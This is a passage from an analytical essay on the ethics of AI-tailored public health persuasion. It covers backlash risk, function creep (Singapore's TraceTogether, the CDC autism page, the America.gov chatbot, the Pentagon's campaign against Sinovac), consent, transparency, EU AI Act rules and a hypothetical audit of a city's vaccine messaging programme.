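| 10% | 1 point | 2 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 2 points |

If the backlash made everyone ignore the next reminder, the city would lose only the 1 point or so that a reminder adds. The loss would reach 2 points only if the backlash also put off some people who would have gone to a clinic without a reminder. That could happen if the scandal made people doubt the vaccine itself, but annoyance at a text message would not be enough. If the chance of a backlash were 20%, however, losing the reminder's effect would by itself cancel the gain.

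A backlash is less likely with the chatbot and the declared-data message than with the inferred-profile message, because the driver can see what they are based on and a newspaper would have little to expose. If the chance of a backlash against them were 1%, the later fall would have to exceed 20 points to outweigh a gain of 0.2 points. The inferred-profile message depends on a secret that the contractor's staff know and that the driver and his neighbour could discover by chance if they compared their phones.

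The rule assumes the second emergency will come and be as deadly as the first. Let *q* be the chance that it comes while people still remember the scandal, and *s* the ratio of deaths per missed vaccination in the second emergency to deaths per missed vaccination in the first. Tailoring then loses if *g* < *q* × *p* × *s* × *L*. If *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 5, the break-even fall is 0.8 points instead of 2.

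This version still leaves a lot out. Tailoring would look worse if distrust reduced routine childhood vaccination between the two emergencies, and better if a helpful tailored message raised trust. Plain reminders can annoy people too, so *p* should include only the chance of backlash that tailoring adds. The rule also counts only vaccinations, so if the department manipulates the driver and nobody ever finds out, that counts as a pure gain.

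Evidence for the inputs is poor. The gain of 0.2 points is only an assumption. We can estimate the chance of a backlash only by guessing how likely the secret is to come out and how much people would mind. The closest evidence on the later fall in vaccination comes from Batteux and colleagues, who measured stated intentions in one hypothetical scenario about an overconfident announcement. Nobody can convert the effect they found, a third of a standard deviation, into percentage points of vaccination in a future epidemic.

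The damage may also fade. *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) describes research on 1.1 million people which found that much COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy reflected concrete worries that eased with time, and that many hesitant people eventually got vaccinated. Such worries can ease as evidence of a vaccine's safety builds up, but anger at having been secretly profiled might last longer, since no later evidence would show that it was mistaken.

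A randomized trial of the messages could not measure a scandal's effect on trust, because the holdout group would hear about the scandal too. Before any emergency, the city could run a cheaper study. It could describe the three designs to random groups of residents, ask how much they trust the health department, and invite everyone to get a flu vaccine a few months later. Vaccination records would show whether learning about secret profiling made people less likely to get the vaccine.

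## Later misuse of the data, the tools and the authority

When the epidemic ends, the city will still have the delivery driver's profile, the software that chose his text and a contractor who knows how to run both. Even if the health department used them only to promote the vaccine, a later mayor could use them to find people who owe the city money, or to win an election. "Function creep" is the name for this spread of data or tools from the purpose that justified them to other purposes. People who fear it can argue as follows:

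1. In an emergency, a government builds the capability to persuade people individually.
2. The capability outlasts the emergency.
3. Some later officials will have other aims.
4. The safeguards depend on those same officials.
5. So building the capability makes later misuse more likely.

The conclusion is about likelihood, so a single well-run programme or scandal cannot settle it. Past cases can still show whether each step happens in practice.

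### What a later government would inherit

Later city administrations would inherit the personal data, the persuasion tools and a public that had grown used to them. How much they inherited would depend on how the program was designed.

| Design | Data | Tools | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in chatbot | Transcripts, if the department keeps them | A program whose instructions officials can edit | Residents ask a government program for advice |
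| Declared-data message | Phone numbers and stated concerns | Software that fits texts to concerns | Residents tell the authority about themselves |
| Inferred-profile message | Combined records and trait scores for a million people | A model that picks texts by trait | Officials profile residents without telling them |

People tell a chatbot things they would not put on a form, and the transcripts preserve them. If the driver asks whether a cousin without residence papers can get the vaccine, the department has a record that the cousin exists.

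The tools lose their value fastest. Dolores Albarracín, whose team built the system that suggested HIV posts to health agencies, told Penn LDI that users should collect new training data every few years, or more often if the issue is volatile. Personal data stays useful longer, since the driver will probably still have the same name, family and phone number when the next mayor takes office.

Public acceptance is harder to observe. In experiments by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people thought less of an organization that used a chatbot to contact them. A few years of useful health texts might weaken that reaction, though nobody has tested this. That would help the next vaccination campaign, but it would also help a mayor who wanted to defend his record. Officials may also get used to profiling, since a second contract needs less argument once the city's lawyers have approved the first, but this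 is untested too.

### Contact tracing in Singapore

Singapore began using emergency data for another purpose before the emergency was over. Its TraceTogether programme, launched in March 2020, used Bluetooth signals to record which phones had been near one another. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data was "purely for contact tracing". In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, the government told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and Balakrishnan said they had already done so in a murder case. He said he had not been thinking of the criminal procedure law when he made his promise.

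This supports the claim that data collected in an emergency will be used for other purposes, but it happened without later officials who had other aims. The same government was in office, solving a murder is a respectable purpose, and the police power to demand evidence was older than the app. The safeguards were also partly restored. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime, and in 2023 the government announced that it had deleted the identifiable data, except some kept for the murder case.

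A new government can use health data in ways that patients would fear more. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that US health officials had given the Department of Homeland Security personal data, including immigration status, on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Twenty states sued, arguing that the department would use the data for immigration enforcement. Medicaid is not an emergency programme, so the case is not evidence about the first step. But it is relevant to the culturally adapted vaccine message, which promised not to share personal information with outside agencies, because a health department could make that promise sincerely and still be unable to hold later officials to it.

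### The CDC's page on autism

New officials also inherit an agency's name. Until November 2025, the CDC said on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November it replaced that text with a new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, in which it says its old position lacks evidence because research has not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to babies.

In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, says more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, involving over 5.6 million people, have found no link between vaccines and autism.

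Much of the new text misleads by quoting real reviews selectively. It cites a 2012 finding that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Reviewers use that phrase when there are few good studies, which is no reason to suspect a link. On the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the officials behind the new text concede that reviews found no association "with a high strength of evidence". They then discount the studies, partly because observational research cannot prove causation. By that standard, no amount of observational research could clear a vaccine. Someone who checked each quotation separately might approve most of them.

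The agency had at least three safeguards against such a change. One was review by its own specialists. CBS News reports that earlier changes had always involved experts at two of the CDC's centres, but this time political appointees in the parent department devised the text and told an employee to post it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered the change himself. Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, confirmed that the agency's scientists had no part in the change, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

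Another safeguard was a political promise. To win the support of Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose approval was critical to his confirmation, Kennedy had promised not to remove statements from the website that vaccines do not cause autism. Officials therefore kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", but they added an asterisk and reversed everything under it. Axios found a note further down the page explaining that the heading remained because of the agreement with the Senate committee's chair.

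The last safeguard was the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and sound. The officials cited this law as their reason for the change. It also lets the public request corrections, and four days later Larson (2025), a scientist with 13 years' experience in fields including immunology and vaccines, asked for the page to be corrected and removed. But such requests go to the department responsible for the information, which Kennedy runs.

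The case strongly supports the claims that later officials may have different aims and that safeguards can depend on those officials. It does not support the claim that emergencies create the danger, because the CDC had built its reputation over nearly 80 years and rewriting a web page does not require AI.

The new text alleges that federal agencies had said vaccines do not cause autism "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". The old statement was accurate, so the allegation is a poor reason to withdraw it. But it should worry any health department considering manipulation, because if an agency really had sent people frightening stories chosen for their anxieties, a successor who wanted to discredit vaccines could publish the records.

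It is unclear how many people the new page influenced. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had already heard the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Most people were uncertain about the link rather than firmly convinced of it, so doubt from an official source could influence them. But Axios cites a Pew Research Center survey finding that the administration's weaker guidance on COVID-19 vaccines had not significantly changed people's willingness to get them. Most people had not heard of the guidance or said it would not affect their decision. Official messages may have about as little effect when they discourage vaccination as when they promote it.

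An agency also loses authority when it misuses it. Several doctors and public health advocates told CIDRAP News that nobody could trust the CDC any longer. If parents agree, the page will do less harm, but they may also ignore the CDC's advice in the next epidemic. The administration also went beyond the web page. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) describes its work on a presidential order about childhood vaccines at a time when Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence linking them to autism.

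### A chatbot that answers from official sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and only provides information for now, with forms, applications and renewals planned from 2027. Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, reports that the president also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. The chatbot would then operate alongside a good deal of personal data.

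At first the chatbot contradicted President Donald Trump, who had launched it. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked it about Trump's claim that the country required "72 jabs" for children. It replied that the country did not, and explained from CDC material that with combination vaccines, children need fewer injections than the number of diseases covered. It answered a question about grocery prices correctly in the morning, refused to answer it in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening.

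The chatbot's answers about the 2020 election changed too. On launch day it replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it told users that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still corrected the president's claim that inflation under his predecessor had been the worst ever. Nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had ordered the change, and a general filter on political questions would have looked the same to users. The episode shows how quickly a government chatbot's answers can change for everyone without a public explanation, though it does not show that officials used the chatbot to persuade.

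In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder reports asking it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and getting some right answers and some wrong ones. The government promises "simple answers only from official government sources" on the site, and the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. Limiting a chatbot to approved sources makes it less likely to invent facts, as with the HPV chatbot in China. But if officials include a misleading page among those sources, an accurate summary of it will also mislead.

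The same would be true in the city. If the department limits its chatbot to statements that staff have checked, whoever controls the list controls what it says. A later health commissioner could replace twenty statements in an afternoon, and the chatbot would give the new answers in the same friendly tone. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that people may place more trust in conversational AI, and that they are more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources.

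### The Pentagon's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

The US military ran a secret campaign against a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine from 2020 to mid-2021, Reuters revealed in June 2024. It used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against Sinovac, one of the first COVID-19 vaccines their country could get. Reuters identified at least 300 Twitter accounts, most of them created in the summer of 2020, that posed as ordinary Filipinos. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign spread the idea that Islamic law might forbid the vaccine because it could contain pork gelatine. The military wanted to counter China's influence and went ahead although American diplomats objected. A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters.

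This is the clearest example of officials putting another aim above people's health, and internal objections did not stop them. But the military had units and contractors for covert influence before the pandemic, and it applied them to a health question. The misuse argument predicts the reverse, that a government will use a capability built for health for something else. Reuters also could not measure how many people went unvaccinated because of the posts.

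None of these cases shows a government building tailored AI persuasion for an epidemic and then using it for another purpose. Each supports part of the argument and involves different people and technology. Together, they make the full sequence plausible but don't show how likely it is.

### Whether a bad government needs the inheritance

A defender of the city's programme can reply that an unscrupulous mayor could misuse AI persuasion without it. The software is cheap, and Hackenburg and Tappin's team trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Albarracín says any group could set up a system like hers, because the design is public. The Pentagon did not need a health department's help. If misuse would happen anyway, cancelling the programme would not prevent it and would deprive the city of a useful tool.

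The reply is right that the city is answerable only for the risk it adds. That risk is the chance that a later administration would misuse a system it inherited, minus the chance that it would build and misuse its own if it inherited none. If those chances are 10% and 8%, the city has added two percentage points of risk.

For persuasion software, *b* is probably close to *a*, because a mayor's campaign could buy something similar within weeks. For data, *b* is well below *a*. To profile a million residents from scratch, a mayor would have to find the records, persuade agencies to release them, obtain legal authority to combine them and pay for the work. Each step takes time and gives a journalist, a council member or a civil servant the chance to object. A mayor who inherited the profile could skip all of these steps. If *b* were 2% for the profile, the city would have added eight points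 to the risk. These percentages are invented, but the difference between software and data would hold for any realistic ones.

Legal authority may be harder to obtain in ordinary times than the data or the tools. A legislature that would normally refuse to let officials combine purchase records with benefits files might agree during a frightening week of an epidemic. A later government could then keep that power by leaving the law in place.

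Tailoring could be dangerous even if its effect is small. If it adds only 0.2 percentage points to vaccination, it may add no more to a political campaign, but that is 2,000 people in a million, enough to decide some mayoral elections. Conversations with a chatbot could matter more. In Hackenburg's experiments they changed political opinions a good deal, at least for a while, whereas language models have barely changed recorded vaccinations. A chatbot built to promote a vaccine might therefore be better at changing political opinions than at promoting the vaccine, if residents were willing to discuss politics with it. Weak persuasion also doesn't make the data safe, because officials could misuse it for other purposes. For example, a list of people without residence papers is dangerous even if it is never used to send messages.

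### Safeguards and who controls them

Albarracín told Penn LDI that any technology can serve good or evil, and named three protections against misuse: platforms that regulate misinformation, audiences that leave platforms where it prevails, and government agencies that send frequent, science-based messages. These protections are reasonable against misuse from outside government, but they help much less when an agency is misusing the technology, because residents cannot switch health departments as they can switch platforms.

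The city could keep the system away from political offices by putting it under a health officer with a fixed term and barring the mayor's staff from editing its instructions. At the CDC, specialist review seems to have been a custom, and one order from above was enough to bypass it. A law requiring the review would give staff grounds to refuse such an order and outsiders grounds to sue. The law would have to protect the substance of the advice, since the agreement with Cassidy shows that officials can preserve a heading while changing the advice under it. But voters could not easily remove an independent health officer who was wrong, and the public would have less say over how the city tries to influence them.

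Since 1951, the US Congress has attached a condition to spending laws that forbids agencies to use the money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorized. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interprets this to cover self-praise by agencies, purely partisan material and covert propaganda, which hides the government's role as its source.

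The GAO has enforced the ban mainly by publishing findings. In 2004 it found that the agency running Medicare had broken the rule by making video segments about a new drug benefit look like independent news reports. In 2005 it found that the Education Department had covertly paid a commentator to promote a schools law. In 2015 it faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for a social media campaign in which supporters posted a message the agency had written and their followers could not see where it came from. But the executive branch does not have to accept these findings. The Justice Department told agencies in 2005 that they could keep making unattributed video segments if the content was purely informational. An agency that breaks the rule normally has to report the breach to Congress and the president, but no prosecutor appears to have ever charged an official over such a breach.

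Even strict enforcement would miss most of the relevant cases. The CDC published its autism page under its own name, so the source was not covert. The government-wide ban covers only propaganda within the United States, so it gave Filipinos little protection. It also would not cover the text about the father who brought the virus home, because the health department sent it under its own name and the ban does not address hidden reasons for choosing a message. The ban restricts federal money, so it would not apply to a city that paid for its own messages.

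Purpose limits deal more directly with function creep. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. A health department that gathered phone numbers for vaccine reminders could not simply pass them to the mayor's campaign. But the regulation lets governments pass laws allowing new uses for aims such as public security, if those laws are necessary and proportionate. The US Privacy Act limits how federal agencies share records, but it exempts "routine uses" that the agencies themselves announce, and it does not cover city records.

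A legal limit on how data may be used also depends on officials obeying it. In Germany, the Luca app recorded visits to restaurants, and the law allowed its data to be used only for tracing infections. In January 2022 the broadcaster SWR reported that police in Mainz had obtained Luca data through the local health department to find witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. Prosecutors apologized and said they would not use the data. The law had not prevented this use, but it made clear that it was a breach. In Singapore, the police had acted within the law, so Parliament first had to decide what the rule should be.

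An expiry date means that a programme's supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to end it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary powers two years, and they lapsed on schedule in March 2022. The American power to demand business records for terrorism investigations, passed after the attacks of September 2001, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it repeatedly and it lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date is therefore most useful when renewal requires fresh evidence, such as a trial showing that the tailored messages still do better than a plain reminder. It should also be a calendar date, because a power tied to the end of an emergency can last a long time. The US federal public health emergency for COVID-19 lasted more than three years, until May 2023.

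A later official can repeal a purpose limit or renew a power, but cannot easily restore deleted data. The department could keep the phone numbers, which the plain reminder needs, and delete the rest when the campaign ends. It would also have to delete any copies the contractor holds, as well as the trait scores and the model trained on them, because these carry much of the same information. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered similar deletions in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, destroy photos it had wrongly kept and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

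Not keeping the data is easier still. The chatbot can answer the driver's question about lost pay without storing the conversation, and the department can erase his answer on the form once it has sent him the Saturday hours. The inferred-profile message cannot work this way, because someone has to assemble records on a million people before the department sends the first text.

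## Consent, transparency and audit as conditions of legitimate use

Deleting the delivery driver's data protects him once the epidemic is over. While the messages are going out, the health department can also protect him by asking for his agreement, telling him what it is doing, and letting outsiders check its work.

### Three kinds of consent

A driver consents to data use when he ticks a box that lets the health department keep his answer about time off work and write to him about it. He consents to persuasion when he opens the chatbot knowing its purpose is to get people vaccinated. A legislature can also approve the programme on behalf of everyone, including residents who would have refused if asked.

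A person can give one kind of consent without the others. A patient may let researchers use her medical records but not want to receive persuasive messages based on them, and someone who enjoys arguing with a chatbot may object if it reads his benefits file first.

In *Ethical Considerations for Digitally Targeted Public Health Interventions*, Susser advises officials to be wary of targeting health messages with information people disclosed on social media unless they have given "clear, explicit, affirmative consent". But the driver can meaningfully consent only to uses he can imagine. He knows what the department might do with his statement "I cannot take time off work", but not what a model might infer from two years of his shopping. Some of the records about him also come from other people, whose consent does not cover him.

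Agreement to be persuaded can justify strong methods. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a program that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, which the Commission does not consider manipulative if the program works openly and users freely choose it. Similarly, a man who is afraid of needles could ask the health department to keep texting him until he gets vaccinated. His agreement covers only the methods he knows about, and he can withdraw it at any time.

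Legislative approval adds public debate and written limits, and voters can remove the legislators who gave it. However, a majority can approve a practice that mostly affects a minority, such as profiling people who claim benefits.

European data protection law relies more on legislation than on individual consent in such cases. The General Data Protection Regulation says that people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority asks, because the authority has much more power than they do. A European health department would therefore usually base its use of personal data on a law that assigns it a public task. Residents would have a right to object to this use, but the department would not need their consent first.

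### Whether an opt-out is enough

In an emergency, a department may not want to wait for a million people to give permission. It could go ahead with everyone who does not object.

For a plain reminder, it is enough that people can reply "stop". An opt-out is also reasonable for a declared-data message, provided the form explained how the department would use the answers. It works badly for an inferred-profile message because the profiling happens before the person can opt out. The contractor has already combined the driver's records by the time he sees the opt-out link under the story about the father, so opting out only stops further messages.

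The department would have to notify people before it profiled them. At a cent per text, notifying a million people would cost $10,000, and the department could give them a week to object. Few epidemics are too urgent for a week's wait, since the department can send the plain reminder in the meantime. In the European Union, an organization that gets someone's data from elsewhere to write to them must normally tell them so by its first message. A city there would probably need a special law to send the inferred-profile message without that notice.

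Even with advance notice, silence is weak evidence of agreement. If 2% of residents opted out, the department could not tell how many of the other 98% approved and how many had never read the notice. An opt-out is therefore easiest to defend when the people who don't use it would not be surprised or upset to learn what the department did.

### Who would agree

Requiring people to opt in may exclude the people the department most wants to persuade. Suppose 600,000 of the city's unvaccinated adults are undecided or keep putting the vaccine off, and 400,000 have decided against it. If 30% of the undecided and 5% of the refusers agree to tailored messages, the department can message 180,000 undecided people and 20,000 refusers. Refusers make up 40% of the unvaccinated but only 10% of those who agree. These figures are invented, and real ones cannot be estimated from the trials of tailored vaccine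 messages because those trials mostly enrolled volunteers.

The department would mostly lose the chance to send messages that might not work. Reminders did little for people who had decided against the vaccine, and one tailored correction sometimes hardened the views of the people it was meant for.

The greater loss is among people who fail to agree for other reasons. Someone who reads little English may not understand the form, and someone without residence papers may be afraid to fill it in. Both might want the vaccine but would get only the plain reminder. The department can reduce this loss by translating the form and asking community organizations to help people with it.

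### What there is to disclose

A department that promises transparency could mean several things by it, and each tells the driver something different.

| What the department discloses | What his text might say | What he still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| That it used AI | "A computer program wrote this message." | What the message is for |
| Its aim | "We would like you to get vaccinated." | Why he got this wording |
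| The data behind the message | "You told us you cannot take time off work." | Whether others got different facts |
| What others were told | "Read all versions of this message on our website." | Whether the versions are accurate |

Laws and news stories mostly focus on whether AI was used, which is the least useful thing for the recipient of a message to know. A public archive of messages would do more, because journalists and doctors could compare what a city's health department told different groups. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements, with the main criteria for targeting each one. The city would have to remove personal details first, since a message about a daughter's asthma could identify a family.

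### The publicity condition

Officials cannot explain every choice in a text message, so they need a test for what they may do without explaining it each time. The publicity condition allows an authority to use only methods it could openly defend to the people affected.

The idea comes from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) translates it, actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule behind an action. Kant reasoned that a plan probably does others an injustice if it works only while they don't know about it, or if announcing it would provoke everyone to oppose it.

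The contractor's rule might be "Send frightening family stories to people whom our model scores as anxious." If the city announced this, anxious residents would discount the stories and many others would object. The message based on data residents declared follows the rule "Tell people how to get vaccinated despite the obstacles they reported", which would work just as well if the city announced it.

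The American political philosopher John Rawls thought the rules of a just society should be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does too. The rules must also be clear enough to follow, and people must be able to verify that others are complying. These requirements prevent a government from passing Kant's test simply by announcing something so vague ("we may use data to improve our communications") that nobody could object to it.

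In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply Rawls's publicity principle, that a government should not adopt a policy it could not defend in public, to governments that steer people's choices. One reason they give is practical, since the government faces embarrassment or worse if such a policy comes out. Their main reason is that doing so disrespects citizens by treating them as tools.

The condition allows some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date but is not unjust for that reason. The police can defend the general rule that they sometimes raid without warning. Similarly, the department can announce that it picks some people at random to receive no message, without telling those people that they were picked. Research on central banks suggests that experts dissent less when their minutes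 are published, so the city might also keep its advisers' draft discussions confidential but publish the final instructions.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the condition. He held that an act that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done in secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. If the story about the father saves lives and only its discovery would do harm, Sidgwick's reasoning favours sending it and hiding the reason. But then only the officials could judge whether the secret did more good than harm, and nobody could correct them if they overestimated its effect.

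Passing the test does not make a policy right either. Kant himself noted that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. A government strong enough to ignore objections could announce that it profiles everyone.

### Whether disclosure weakens a message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a concern officials may have about disclosure, that people will ignore a message once they know AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some saw the message labeled as written by an expert AI model, some saw it labeled as written by a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

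The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label increased this by 0.11 points compared with no label (plausible range −1.73 to 1.96). The label made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People did notice the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

A loss of 1.73 points would be about 18% of the total effect. If a vaccine reminder that produces 10,000 vaccinations lost the same share, the city would lose about 1,800 of them. The experiment therefore does not rule out a loss large enough to matter. Older participants also responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, and older people are often most at risk in an epidemic. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which few people had firm views, whereas many people have firm views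 on vaccines.

Other studies have found that people judge arguments less persuasive when a label says AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one such experiment, but also covers work in which disclosure hardly mattered for messages matched to the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of a message do not always track its effect, so people can rate an AI-written message lower and still change their minds as much.

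Research on nudges suggests that departments can disclose more than their use of AI. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on standing desks, cites several studies in which telling people about a nudge, how it worked or what it was for did not significantly weaken it. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that volunteering the information made people more likely to accept an online default, the option that applies unless they change it. These findings contradict a frequent criticism, recounted in *Nudgeability*, that nudges work only "in the dark".

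Defaults are a favourable case for disclosure, though, because someone who learns why a box is already ticked still has to untick it. A reader who learns why he was sent a frightening story can stop being moved by it. Participants in the nudge studies were also not told that a contractor had profiled them. The studies give reason to expect that adding "You told us you cannot take time off work" would barely weaken a message, but they provide little evidence about messages that depend on a hidden profile.

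The result that reassures officials should worry everyone else, because a label that does not make people more sceptical will not protect them from a false or unfair message. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that labels probably improve transparency but that other measures must address the persuasion itself.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation and requires disclosure in other cases. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, changed several of the Act's dates (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

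| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and labelling certain published content | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |

The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned it in training. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines mention highly persuasive messages tailored to personal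 data as a possible example of a banned technique.

The city's messages probably fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm. The guidelines describe a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and conclude that the ban does not apply because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. A department could make the same argument for a text that frightens the driver into getting a safe vaccine. A separate ban on exploiting age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation also requires significant harm. The law therefore does not settle whether manipulating people for their own good is acceptable.

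The disclosure duties cover public authorities, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A city that launched a chatbot under its own name would have to tell people at the start of their first conversation that they were talking to AI, unless this was obvious.

People who receive written messages get less protection. A public body must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform people about matters such as public health, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission (2026) explains that "published" means accessible to a fairly large and indeterminate number of readers, and excludes private correspondence. The city would therefore have to label an AI-written warning on its website or meet the conditions for the exception, but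 apparently would not have to do either for a text written only for the driver, even though he is less able to find out what other people were told.

The law also wouldn't require the department to tell him that a model had scored him as anxious. The duty to disclose emotion recognition applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the contractor used his purchases. Data protection law is more likely to help him, because it gives him rights over the profile itself.

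Rules elsewhere also focus on the use of AI. Under a 2024 California law, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services and benefits must say so and explain how to reach a human employee. Neither law requires an agency to show that its messages are accurate or effective.

### What an auditor would check

An audit can examine the full range of tailored messages, which no single recipient sees. Susser suggests that health organizations store their messages, log who has seen them and give auditors access. He also recommends regular checks for bias, because targeting software can miss marginalized groups or send them inaccurate information.

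The auditor should read a random sample of stored messages and check each claim against the medical evidence, not just against the department's approved statements. The auditor also needs every version of the model's instructions and a record of who changed them and when, because an instruction such as "secure a booking" can explain a pattern that is hard to see in any one message.

Comparing the vaccination records of people who got tailored messages with those of the holdout and plain-reminder groups shows whether the tailoring works. Comparing results across groups of residents shows who benefits, but the differences can be misleading when the groups are small. If 5,000 Portuguese speakers got a tailored text and 2,000 got the plain reminder, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly two percentage points in their vaccination rates. Complaints reveal intrusions the auditor had not thought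 to look for, but seldom false claims.

Storing messages conflicts with the advice to keep as little data as possible. The auditor could keep a small random sample of chatbot conversations, with names removed, and delete it after a few weeks. Staff could also ask the chatbot the same set of questions every day to detect changes in its answers without recording anyone's private worries.

The mayor should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditor. The contract should give the auditor access to the contractor's system, because otherwise the contractor could refuse access by calling its methods a trade secret.

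### An audit of the city's programme

Suppose 400,000 residents have filled in the form and agreed to declared-data messages. The department randomly assigns 250,000 of them to receive a tailored text, 100,000 to receive the plain reminder, and 50,000 to receive nothing. A month later, the auditor reports the following hypothetical findings.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Vaccination rates | 12.0% with no message, 13.0% with the reminder, 13.3% with the tailored text |
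| Accuracy | 6 of 3,000 sampled texts gave unsafe advice |
| Groups | All 6 went to people who had reported a severe allergy |
| Complaints | 11 people asked how the department knew they cared for a disabled relative |
| Instructions | In the second week, an official added "remove any obstacle to booking" |

The tailored text did 0.3 percentage points better than the reminder, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 0.55. That is roughly 750 extra vaccinations. All 11 people who complained had mentioned their relative in the form's comment box and forgotten, but the department should still have said where it got the information.

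A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. In this example, the auditor finds 6 faulty texts in a sample of 3,000, or 0.2%, but all six were among the 60 sent to people with a severe allergy, so one in ten of those was unsafe. Among the 5,000 such people who got a tailored text, that suggests about 500 unsafe messages, though the true number could be anywhere from about 190 to 1,000. Doctors advise people with a severe allergy to speak to a doctor before the injection. The faulty texts told them that an allergy was no reason to wait and linked to a walk-in clinic, apparently because the model had treated the warning as an obstacle to booking.

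The department should stop the tailored messages on the same day as this finding, before anyone has been hurt. It should contact all 5,000 people, since it does not know which of them got bad advice. It should also stop tailoring for everyone else, because the instruction applied to every message. If the instruction had caused another fault that affected only 50 residents, the sample of 3,000 would more likely than not have missed it. In the EU, continuing to send such texts might also break the ban on deceptive techniques, since significant harm is likely here.

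Stopping the tailored messages does less harm than it seems, because everyone can get the plain reminder instead. The city loses only the roughly 750 vaccinations that tailoring adds in this group. If every 2,000 vaccinations avert one death, losing those 750 would lead to less than half an additional death on average, or nearly four if the disease were ten times as deadly.

Some limits of an audit remain however large the sample. An audit finds most problems after people have read the messages, and auditors cannot tell from wording alone whether a true story informs readers or exploits their fear. An audit also covers only what the department has logged.

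### Whether the conditions are too weak or too strict

Some critics would say no set of conditions is enough. Officials write the consent form, decide what to publish and fund the auditor, and in an emergency they may be able to suspend the rules. A programme that has passed an audit may also seem respectable enough to expand. On this view, the conditions make it easier to introduce a power governments should not have.

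Safeguards can fail, but that objection would also count against much that health departments already do, including holding medical records. It is strongest against the inferred-profile message. The conditions cannot make secret profiling legitimate, because the department would have to ask the driver for consent and tell him which data it had used. The profile would then no longer be secret, and the message would become much like one based on declared data.

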